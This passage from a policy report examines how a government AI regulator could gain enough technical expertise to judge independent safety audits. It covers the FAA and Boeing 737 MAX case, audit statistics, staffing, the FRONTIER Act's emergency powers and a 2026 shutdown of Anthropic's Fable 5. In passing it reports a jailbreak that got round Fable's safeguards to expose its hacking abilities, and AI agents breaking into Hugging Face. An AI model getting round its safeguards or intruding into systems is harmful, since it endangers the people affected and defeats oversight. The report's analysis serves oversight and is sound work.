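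Several official reviews examined how much the FAA had understood. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the project and too little awareness of MCAS among them. The FAA therefore couldn't have properly assessed how Boeing proposed to certify the system, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found that Boeing hadn't adequately briefed regulators, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

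The transport department's inspector general concluded that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reports that both organisations had followed the established certification process. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reports that the FAA had relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes in the new aircraft, and that Boeing left MCAS off the list. Some Boeing engineers worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf, according to Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*. The harshest criticism came from Democratic staff on the House committee, who described "grossly insufficient oversight" by an agency they said the industry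 had captured.

So the FAA's trouble began with specifying the work. Its engineers could have challenged the safety assessment of the aggressive version of MCAS, but they first had to learn that this version existed and deserved their attention. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if a developer gave an audited model new tools, or let it run unsupervised for days instead of minutes, and described this as a minor update. Officials can require a list of changes without help from engineers, but they need someone who can identify which changes matter.

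The case doesn't show that regulators should never delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that American airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years under this certification system, and it took no position on whether ODA was a good idea. Boeing's delegated staff worked for Boeing. An outside AI auditor would at least have a different employer, but would still miss a change it didn't know about.

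Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate essential flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each member of a large manufacturer's delegated unit and assign its own staff to advise them. It can't delegate the assessment of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts.

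The Act allows larger penalties for manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegated staff, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Lawyers can enforce these penalties. Most of the other reforms brought FAA specialists back into delegated work, which an agency can do only if it has specialists. The reforms also took time, and in June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule on certifying changed aircraft.

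### Two calculations an official should be able to follow

Much of the skill needed to read an audit report is ordinary statistics. The numbers in both calculations below are illustrative.

Suppose an auditor asks a model for dangerous help in 100 independent trials, and the safeguards hold every time. They may still fail sometimes. If they failed 3% of the time, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out failure rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. If 10,000 people each tried once at a 3% failure rate, about 300 of them would get dangerous help.

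If every trial is clean, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. With 300 trials the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The official should also ask whether the trials were independent. The agency may learn little more from a hundred rewordings of one question than from a single trial, and none of them covers an attacker who uses a method the auditor didn't think of.

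The other calculation concerns how far to trust a pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a good auditor and a poor one each pass 90% of the 900 safe models. The table compares their results.

| | Auditor catches 80% of unsafe models | Auditor catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models passed | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models passed | 810 | 810 |
| All models passed | 830 | 870 |
| Share of passed models that are unsafe | 2.4% | 6.9% |
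| Share of failed models that are actually safe | 53% | 69% |

A pass from the poor auditor is nearly three times as likely to be wrong as a pass from the good one. But their pass rates are close, at 83% of models for the good auditor and 87% for the poor one. An agency that sees perhaps 20 reports a year would not notice that difference, so it has to measure the catch rate some other way.

The bottom row shows that even the good auditor is wrong about slightly more than half of the models it fails, because safe models are much more common than unsafe ones. This is a good reason to repeat a failed test before treating the result as settled, and to keep precautions in place until then.

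Nobody knows what share of frontier models is unsafe, and the results of the calculation depend heavily on it. If the share were 30%, a model that passed would be unsafe 8.7% of the time with the good auditor and 22% with the poor one. An official can still use the calculation by asking the auditor what share it assumes, trying a higher one, and seeing whether the agency would remain comfortable with a pass.

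### Measuring the catch rate

A government institute can estimate what share of faults an auditor catches by planting some. The licensing exams discussed earlier would do this openly, but planting faults in a real audit, when the auditor doesn't expect them, reveals more. With the developer's cooperation, the institute could add a doctored copy of a model to the set the auditor is testing, or remove an approval from a file of safety records. Only a few people should know, and they must undo the changes before anyone uses the model or relies on the records.

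Suppose the institute plants 20 faults and the auditor finds 16 of them, along with eight real ones. The estimated catch rate is 80%. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about ten real faults, and the auditor missed two. But with such a small sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the institute planted 50 faults and the auditor again found 80% of them, the range would narrow to between 66% and 90%. So the institute would probably have to combine results from several audits to estimate one firm's catch rate with much precision.

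In a blind repeat test, a second team audits the same saved copy of the model without seeing the first team's results, and the first team doesn't know which audits the second team will repeat. These tests don't need planted faults. The Gujarat experiment used much the same check.

Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The overlap can be used to estimate the share of faults each team catches. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it catches about 50%. The first team found six of the second team's 10, so it catches about 60%. If the first team's 12 faults are about 60% of the total, there are about 20 faults in all. The teams found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four.

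This estimate is too optimistic if both teams use the same methods, because they will tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same difficult ones. The agency should therefore choose a second team with a different approach. Planting convincing faults and deciding whether two findings describe the same fault both take expertise, so an institute would have to do both. An official can then do the remaining arithmetic, which is simple.

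### Hundreds of staff, or a few dozen?

Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of staff for a large jurisdiction on the number of public employees who worked on audits in several American industries. They scaled each number to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year. The 1,800 people in aviation became 600 to 900, the 1,200 who review medical devices became 100 to 200, and the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity became 1,250 to 2,000. They then assumed that AI would need roughly as many staff as industries that are similarly critical and have similarly concentrated markets.

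Estimates based on the three most comparable industries therefore range from 100 to 2,000 staff, so "hundreds" is a reasonable middle but only a rough estimate. The nuclear figure is high because the method treats nuclear cybersecurity as an industry worth only $500 million to $800 million, and so multiplies the number of inspectors by at least 31. The method would also double the required staff if AI revenue doubled, even if the same few companies were training the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits a country needs.

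Their estimate is for a public body that does critical audits itself. Where public bodies mostly oversee private auditors, as with radio devices and company accounts, they count fewer than 30 public staff. But checking auditors properly can also be expensive: the figure for company accounts evidently leaves out the PCAOB, which has a budget of about $400 million.

Published figures for the existing AI bodies are only a rough guide to their expertise. In 2025, the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only one of the office's units specialised in AI safety. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had much less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. At an illustrative $250,000 per employee, the full amount would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Either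 body may have grown or shrunk since. By late July 2026, CAISI had recently lost two senior people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on one threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, a body with 40 technical staff could test one developer for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks at the same time, but would have only four people left to test other developers.

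### The office that would run the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the director of CAISI responsible for licensing and overseeing independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress had allowed CAISI's predecessor for 2024. It would also have let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale, which is probably essential when it competes with AI companies for staff.

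The July version of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It gives most of the work to the new Under Secretary, whose office is established only by one line in the bill's definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only very limited fees. Congress could still fund the office through an ordinary spending bill, and the sponsors may add the missing provisions as they rework the text.

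Within 180 days, this office would have to finish the licensing rules for auditors, set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, define which changes to a model count as substantial, and set up confidential channels for reports of incidents and catastrophic risks. After that it would receive the frameworks, audits and adequacy assessments, and advise the Secretary of Commerce on emergency orders. If the Under Secretary hired as carefully as the UK AI Security Institute does, they might have to write most of the rules before the first engineer arrived.

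DLA Piper notes that the earlier draft's audit provisions would have expired after three years. An engineer might hesitate to leave a company for a job that could disappear so soon, whatever the salary, so a legislature that wants expert staff has to offer them some job security as well as money.

### Cheaper ways to get expertise

An agency that can't hire enough people has several substitutes, and they do quite different things.

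| Substitute | What it provides | What it can't provide | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondments | Experienced people within months | Lasting knowledge, unless they train others | They return to an employer with an interest in the result |
| Expert panel | Specialist judgement on hard questions | Daily supervision of audits | Members have ties to developers or auditors |
| Shared technical unit | Testers and equipment for several agencies | An official in each agency who can use the results | Agencies compete for its time |
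| Fees on developers | Steady money | Any knowledge at all | The budget depends on a few companies |

Secondments are the quickest way to add expertise. When the United Arab Emirates set up a nuclear regulator, South Korea's technical support organisation seconded staff to it and trained its inspectors on the job, according to the IAEA. ONR accepts that contractors can act as a nuclear company's intelligent customer if they train and work under the company's own arrangements, although it prefers permanent employees where possible. An AI agency could borrow engineers from a government institute or a university if they trained and worked under the agency's arrangements. It should be much more careful about borrowing engineers from developers, and should never let them review their own employer.

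Panels suit questions that come up a few times a year, such as whether a trial with novices was a fair test of biological risk. The IAEA also suggests seeking advice from the regulator's recent retirees, but a new AI agency won't have any for a long time. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping a pool of accredited experts under framework agreements, which settle contract terms in advance, so that an agency can appoint one quickly when a sudden problem arises.

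A shared technical unit is the best of these options for American states. If ten states each paid for three engineers, the unit would have 30, enough for some of them to specialise. Three generalists working for a single state would struggle with a difficult biology report. The states would have to agree beforehand on whose audit comes first, and companies would need assurance that the unit could keep their secrets under ten different public-records laws.

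Fees can fund any of the other options. A levy of $2 million a year from each of five developers would raise $10 million, a small cost for companies that can afford frontier training. The law should set the fee formula so that a developer can't bargain over its payment after a critical report. It should also give the agency a reserve, because losing one of the five payers would cut its income by a fifth.

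### What a team of five can do

Suppose five developers each produce three reports a year, as the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest companies. If two specialists need three weeks to go through each report, the reading takes 90 person-weeks, about as much as two people work in a year. The agency also needs time to plan audits, question auditors and deal with incidents, and enough staff to keep working if someone resigns. Five technical staff is therefore a sensible minimum, though the number is an untested guess.

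The five might be two engineers with experience of evaluating models, a security specialist, a statistician and a former safety auditor from another industry. They could adapt an institute's template to a particular developer and spot important items in a list of changes. They could recalculate the confidence limits in a report, read a sample of transcripts and ask the auditor why it stopped testing when it did. They could also rerun simple benchmarks and arrange blind repeat tests. Most importantly, they could explain to the agency's lawyers how strong a conclusion a finding supports before they build a case on it.

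The team couldn't run a serious test for biological weapons knowledge, safely contain an agent with hacking tools, settle a dispute between two virologists, or continuously monitor what several companies are training. If two developers had serious incidents in the same week, the team would have to neglect one or call for help, so it needs an agreement with an institute in advance.

For every report, a team this small should also record which conclusions it checked, which it accepted on the auditor's word and which it couldn't judge. The agency can then spend its budget for second opinions on the last group, starting with the conclusions where a mistake would do the most harm.

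## Which decisions must the regulator keep, and how wide should its powers be?

Once an agency understands an auditor's finding, someone has to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable and what to do about it. Advocates of independent verification want experts to establish the facts and government to make these decisions. That division would suit an agency without engineers, as long as the law leaves the decisions to government, but the FRONTIER Act leaves a major one to the auditor.

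### Freedman, Scholl and the line between facts and choices

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the system he promotes, in which separate organisations build an AI model, test it and set the standard. Government would define the standard and private experts would test whether a model meets it. Scholl quotes Freedman's hope that this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. An agency of lawyers would then only have to define the standard, which is the kind of work lawyers and elected politicians already do.

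Scholl calls such insulation "fanciful". He points out that vaccines are safe, but the facts about them have not kept them out of politics. He adds that Freedman proposes nothing to stop the same thing happening to AI tests. A government that wanted a popular model on sale before an election could replace the officials who license auditors, or cut the budget of the institute that checks them.

Separating the roles lets outsiders see who made which decision, even though Scholl is right that it won't protect the facts. A court or a journalist can compare an auditor's signed finding with a minister's later decision to overrule it. When the minister's own staff write the finding, they can hide a political choice in a technical estimate without anyone noticing. The regulator should therefore get the finding in writing before it decides, and publish at least a summary along with its decision.

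A harder problem for Freedman is that some questions that look technical require a choice, such as what counts as "acceptable" under the FRONTIER Act.

### An auditor weighing benefits against deaths

In Fortune (2026), Freedman and Gillian Hadfield describe IVOs as technical experts who would evaluate whether companies keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds". The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines those bounds by treating mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of each.

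Suppose three IVOs assess the same model and agree on every fact. In this invented example, the model will bring $15 billion in benefits, of which $6 billion is the developer's profit. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion.

The first IVO weighs the full $15 billion of benefits against the $10 billion loss and passes the model. The second thinks a company's profit shouldn't count as a reason to endanger the public, so it counts only $9 billion of benefits and fails the model. The third counts the profit but believes a million deaths at once are twice as bad as the same number spread over many years, so it puts the loss at $20 billion and also fails the model.

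The three disagree about whose benefits count and how much worse a catastrophe is than a series of smaller accidents. None of them has made a technical mistake, and a degree in machine learning or virology doesn't qualify anyone to settle these questions. The developer would also choose its own IVO, and would naturally prefer the first. Oddly, the definition also allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous, whereas a lift inspector doesn't consider a building's rent when judging whether its lift is safe.

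Under the June draft of the bill, CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, as Hadfield explained in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). In the July version, the statute contains the general formula and the IVO applies it. The Under Secretary could still narrow the IVO's discretion through the minimum requirements for assessments, for example by ruling that profits don't count.

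A numerical threshold would take most of the value judgement away from the IVO. Nuclear regulation has had one since 1986, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. An AI rule might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a disaster killing more than 50 people. If the 1 in 1,000 chance in the example is also per year, all three IVOs would have to fail the model, whatever they thought about profits.

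But nobody can yet estimate such a probability reliably for a frontier model. An IVO might give a best estimate of 1 in 50,000 and admit that the true figure could be as high as 1 in 500. If the model passes on one number and fails on the other, the rule has to specify which one counts, or the IVO will again decide how cautious the country should be. Until the estimates improve, it makes more sense to set thresholds for things testers can measure, such as how long a skilled team takes to get past the safeguards. An institute can advise on what 50 hours or 500 hours would mean in practice, and the government can then pick the number.

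Alternatively, a minister could make the decision and give reasons for it, after the IVO reports the estimated risk, the uncertainty, the expected benefits and the cost of stronger safeguards. A minister can deal with cases that nobody anticipated when setting the threshold, such as a model with dangerous hacking capabilities that hospitals also need to repair their software. But ministers can be swayed by lobbying, and may treat two similar companies differently. It therefore seems best to use a published threshold for ordinary cases and have the minister decide exceptions, with reasons that the legislature can question.

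### What American and European law lets a regulator hand over

American courts limit the government's ability to give private bodies power over other people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry's producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the resulting rule, called the private non-delegation doctrine, a private body may help an agency if the agency has authority over it and keeps the final decision.

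The Supreme Court applied this rule in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telecoms companies pay a charge that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers. A private company estimates how much the subsidies will cost, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. The challengers argued that a private company was in effect setting a tax. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the company only gave advice and the FCC made the decision, although the figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing them.

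The ruling should reassure an agency that expects to accept most of its auditors' findings, because the deciding factor was the FCC's legal power to change the figures. A court might well be satisfied with an agency that has the same power on paper but no engineers. The public shouldn't be, because such an agency might never know when to use that power.

Horse racing is a closer parallel to AI auditing. A 2020 law put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and safety rules across the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer and competition agency with no particular expertise in horse racing, oversees it. In 2022, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement because the FTC could only approve or reject the Authority's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules.

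In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rule-making but objected to the enforcement, because the Authority could investigate people, search their premises and punish them, and the FTC could step in only afterwards. Two other appeals courts had upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision and one of the favourable ones, and told both courts to reconsider in the light of *Consumers' Research*. It didn't resolve the disagreement over enforcement, so anyone who wants to give AI auditors powers like the Authority's should first read what the lower courts have ruled since.

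IVOs under the FRONTIER Act look fairly safe from such a challenge. They would report, recommend and refer, but only the government could stop a release or impose a fine. A law that automatically banned a model when a private auditor rejected it would be more open to challenge. The agency could reduce that risk by letting the developer respond, and then adopting, changing or rejecting the auditor's finding under its own name.

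The EU has an older rule of this kind. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies in Brussels run a levy on scrap metal. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

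A drastic power can pass this test. In 2014 the Court upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency, partly because the law set specific conditions for a ban, required ESMA to consult other bodies first and made any ban temporary. For AI, the *Meroni* principle suggests that the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92 can measure what a model does, but the Commission itself has to decide whether the risk justifies restricting the model.

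### Powers an agency of lawyers can use

Legal authority to make a decision is of little use to officials who can't tell which decision would be good. The powers in current laws and bills vary widely in how much technical judgement they require.

| Power | What officials have to judge | Technical knowledge needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Whether the law covers the request | Almost none | EU AI Act, Article 91 |
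| Enforce filing and audit deadlines | Whether the report arrived | Almost none | FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 |
| Penalise false statements | What the developer claimed and what it knew | Little, if its own records contradict the claim | EU AI Act, Article 101; FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
| Order a fix after an auditor's finding | Whether the finding is sound and the fix would work | Some, plus a second opinion | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
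| Restrict certain customers or uses | How the harm would happen and whether the limit would prevent it | A lot | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
| Suspend the whole model | All of that, plus what users would lose | A lot | FRONTIER Act, section 8; EU AI Act, Article 93 |

Even the simplest powers can be strong, and a lawyer can prove that a developer missed a deadline without any technical knowledge of AI. Starting a year after enactment, the FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers little more than who owns the company, where its offices are and whom to contact, but the penalty would be $10,000 for each day of non-compliance. The maximum penalty for a missing audit would be $1 million a day.

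False statements are harder to prove. To show that "our model can't help anyone build a weapon" is untrue, the agency would need to test whether the model can. But Section 4(e) of the bill prohibits statements in a model's transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate, so the agency's lawyers would need evidence of what the developer knew anyway. An internal email reporting that the model failed such a test may be enough to show that the developer knew.

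The European Commission has been able to use all its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and fine a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones. If its evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for refusing. The Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, which is strange, since a mistaken recall does more damage than a mistaken order to reduce risk.

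Before any of these measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. This makes good use of the developer's greater knowledge, but somebody must recognise when an offer sounds impressive and fixes nothing. The AI Office has technical staff who may be able to do this, but an agency without technical staff would have to ask its auditor.

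The FRONTIER Act has a gap between its milder and stronger enforcement powers. If an IVO lists ten weaknesses and the developer honestly replies that it will fix only two, the bill sets no explicit penalty. (It does call for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but these are part of the rules on licensing IVOs and may apply only to the auditors.) Officials could publicise the problem or order another assessment, but the next step up would be an emergency order.

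When the sponsors introduced the bill, Fathom (2026) welcomed it but made a similar point, asking Congress for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. According to Hadfield, the June draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a release that a verifier considered too dangerous.

A corrective order would fill the gap, and even a small agency could use one. After an IVO reported a serious weakness, a second team would try to reproduce it, and the developer would have two weeks to propose a repair. If the two teams agreed that the weakness was real and the proposed repair was inadequate, the agency could order a better repair by a fixed date. If the teams disagreed, the agency would at least know it needed more advice.

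### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government used the most drastic of these powers in June 2026, without a law designed for it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the White House issued an executive order on 2 June asking developers for early access to their models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, Anthropic described it as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Fable had safeguards against such uses, but a related model, Mythos 5, lacked the strictest of them.

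Within days, Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, that could expose the model's hacking abilities. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to sources cited in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Anthropic didn't comply at first, and the government then imposed export controls covering everyone who was not a US person. Anthropic took the models completely offline for 18 days.

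Anthropic disputed that the technique was dangerous. According to Hadfield, it argued that rival models could do the same things and that the government had shown it almost none of the evidence. A week after the shutdown, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that outsiders still didn't know how severe the jailbreak was, or whether officials had acted out of concern for security, dislike of Anthropic or both. When the models returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable. It was odd to speak of approval when the government's executive order had made testing voluntary.

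Next, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request, according to Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional. Ball is affiliated with Fathom and was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the outcome. He argued that voluntary testing had turned into licensing, and that nobody, including the government, knew how to qualify for a licence. Without a standard, he argued, officials would keep refusing to approve powerful models.

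Ball blamed this partly on a lack of expertise. CAISI's newly hired director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job within days. For much of the crisis, the centre's remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work and couldn't talk to other agencies. If those reports are right, the government made its most technical decision of the year largely without its own technical body.

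The jailbreak may still have been as bad as officials feared. But an evaluator could have checked Anthropic's claim about rival models by trying the same requests on them. As Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI told Axios, "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If a hacker could get the same help from a competitor, removing Fable would have improved safety very little.

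In August the White House set up a more regular process but kept the details secret. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the government tests its hacking ability against classified benchmarks, according to an Axios report relayed by Techdirt. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders cannot tell who the evaluators are, whether they are competent or whether their assumptions are sound. It accepts that some secrecy is understandable, since published test questions would help attackers and let developers train for the test. The government could still publish the evaluators' qualifications, the kinds of capability it is concerned about and what happens to a model that fails.

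### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace improvised shutdowns with a procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. For a final order to follow, the Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

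An order could apply to particular customers, uses or channels of access, so the Secretary could switch off a model's hacking tools and leave the rest running. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, which Ball found missing in June. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could apply for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, where the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show adequate evidence for it.

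The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of serious harm to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if any disaster is years away. One Secretary could use that reading to suspend almost any powerful model, while another might wait until an attack was under way. Congress should specify whether the disaster itself must be imminent or only the risk of it.

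If this law had been in force in June, the government could still have taken Fable offline for the full 18 days under a single provisional order. Anthropic would have received a preliminary reason and a list of conditions for ending the order, and Congress would have been told within three days. But the Secretary would have had 30 days to decide after a hearing request, and courts could have heard only constitutional claims until there was a final order.

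The bill's provisions on technical advice are weak. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, and the Under Secretary's office might have no engineers either. A provisional order doesn't require a technical assessment. A final order requires one only if the Secretary has already published methods for making it, so a Secretary who never publishes any methods never has to do an assessment.

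Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But officials might impose export controls again and give a different reason, such as keeping a useful technology away from a foreign rival. A court would then have to decide whether that was their real reason.

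All of this may change. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the two lead sponsors, told an audience in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that by December the other lead sponsor, Lori Trahan, was considering going ahead with a new version that Obernolte had not endorsed.

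### Should strong powers wait for expertise?

One answer to the Fable affair is to give a new agency only the powers in the top half of the table and add the others as it hires people and gains experience, so that its early mistakes are small. A developer wrongly fined for a late report can get its money back, but a mistaken suspension is much harder to undo because, as Ball points out, companies recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. An agency that closed a popular service over a misunderstanding might also lose all its powers. Wills's supervisors would likewise have begun by monitoring companies and become stricter later.

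The objection is that a serious attack may come before Congress grants the regulator more powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the FRONTIER Act was still a draft. Five months later, Congress was no closer to a vote, and Obernolte himself calls the process "frustratingly slow". If every new power needs a new statute, an agency that starts with document requests in 2027 might still have no other powers when a model attacks power stations. Officials would then improvise with whatever export or security law was available, as they did in June.

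A legislature could instead grant all the powers at once but let the agency use the stronger ones only when it has enough qualified staff. However, a government that disliked the agency could block those powers by refusing to fund the posts. An outside body, such as a national audit office, would also have to decide what counts as qualified, so that the agency wasn't assessing itself.

It makes sense to expand the agency's routine powers, and the subjects they cover, only as its expertise grows. Trahan's new version, for example, would reportedly require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Auditors have little experience judging this. An agency could begin by collecting the disclosures, and start ordering changes only once it had learned from them what a well-run company does. Routine approval of every release should come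 last, if at all, because an agency that can't judge a model will either refuse everything, as Ball feared, or sign whatever the auditor sends.

The power to stop a model in an emergency is different, because the agency may need it before it has developed its own expertise. The law can require the agency to take outside technical advice instead. Suppose, hypothetically, that a two-week suspension would cost $500 million and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of disaster in those two weeks is above 0.5%. Officials can calculate that threshold themselves, but they need an expert to judge whether the actual chance is closer to 5% or 0.005%. Even a rough estimate would often be enough to decide.

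The law could require the agency to put a few questions to a government AI institute, or to a standing panel of security-cleared experts, before it issues an order:

- Has someone independent reproduced the problem?
- Can other available models already do the same thing?
- Would the proposed order prevent the harm, and would a narrower one do so too?

The experts would answer in writing within 24 hours, and they could say that they didn't know. If they couldn't respond in time, the agency could act without them, but its order would lapse after 72 hours unless the advice had arrived by then. In June, these rules would have given officials three days to protect the public and then required them to find out whether Anthropic was right about its rivals.

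The agency should be required to ask for this advice, but not to follow it. If the experts had a veto, unelected people would decide how much danger the public must accept. Giving private experts a veto would also raise the constitutional problem from the horseracing cases. An agency that overrules its advisers should publish its reasons once it is safe to do so.

One objection is that twenty-four hours is very little time to examine a frontier model, and experts who find nothing in a day haven't shown that it is safe. Another is that some panel members will have worked for the company or a competitor. If the advisers disagree or are unsure, the agency should begin with the narrowest order that would plausibly work, such as switching off one feature or limiting access to known customers, and widen it if later evidence points to greater danger.

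The agency could also practise by telephoning the panel without warning on a Sunday about a real jailbreak of an old model, and checking whether it gets usable advice by Monday.
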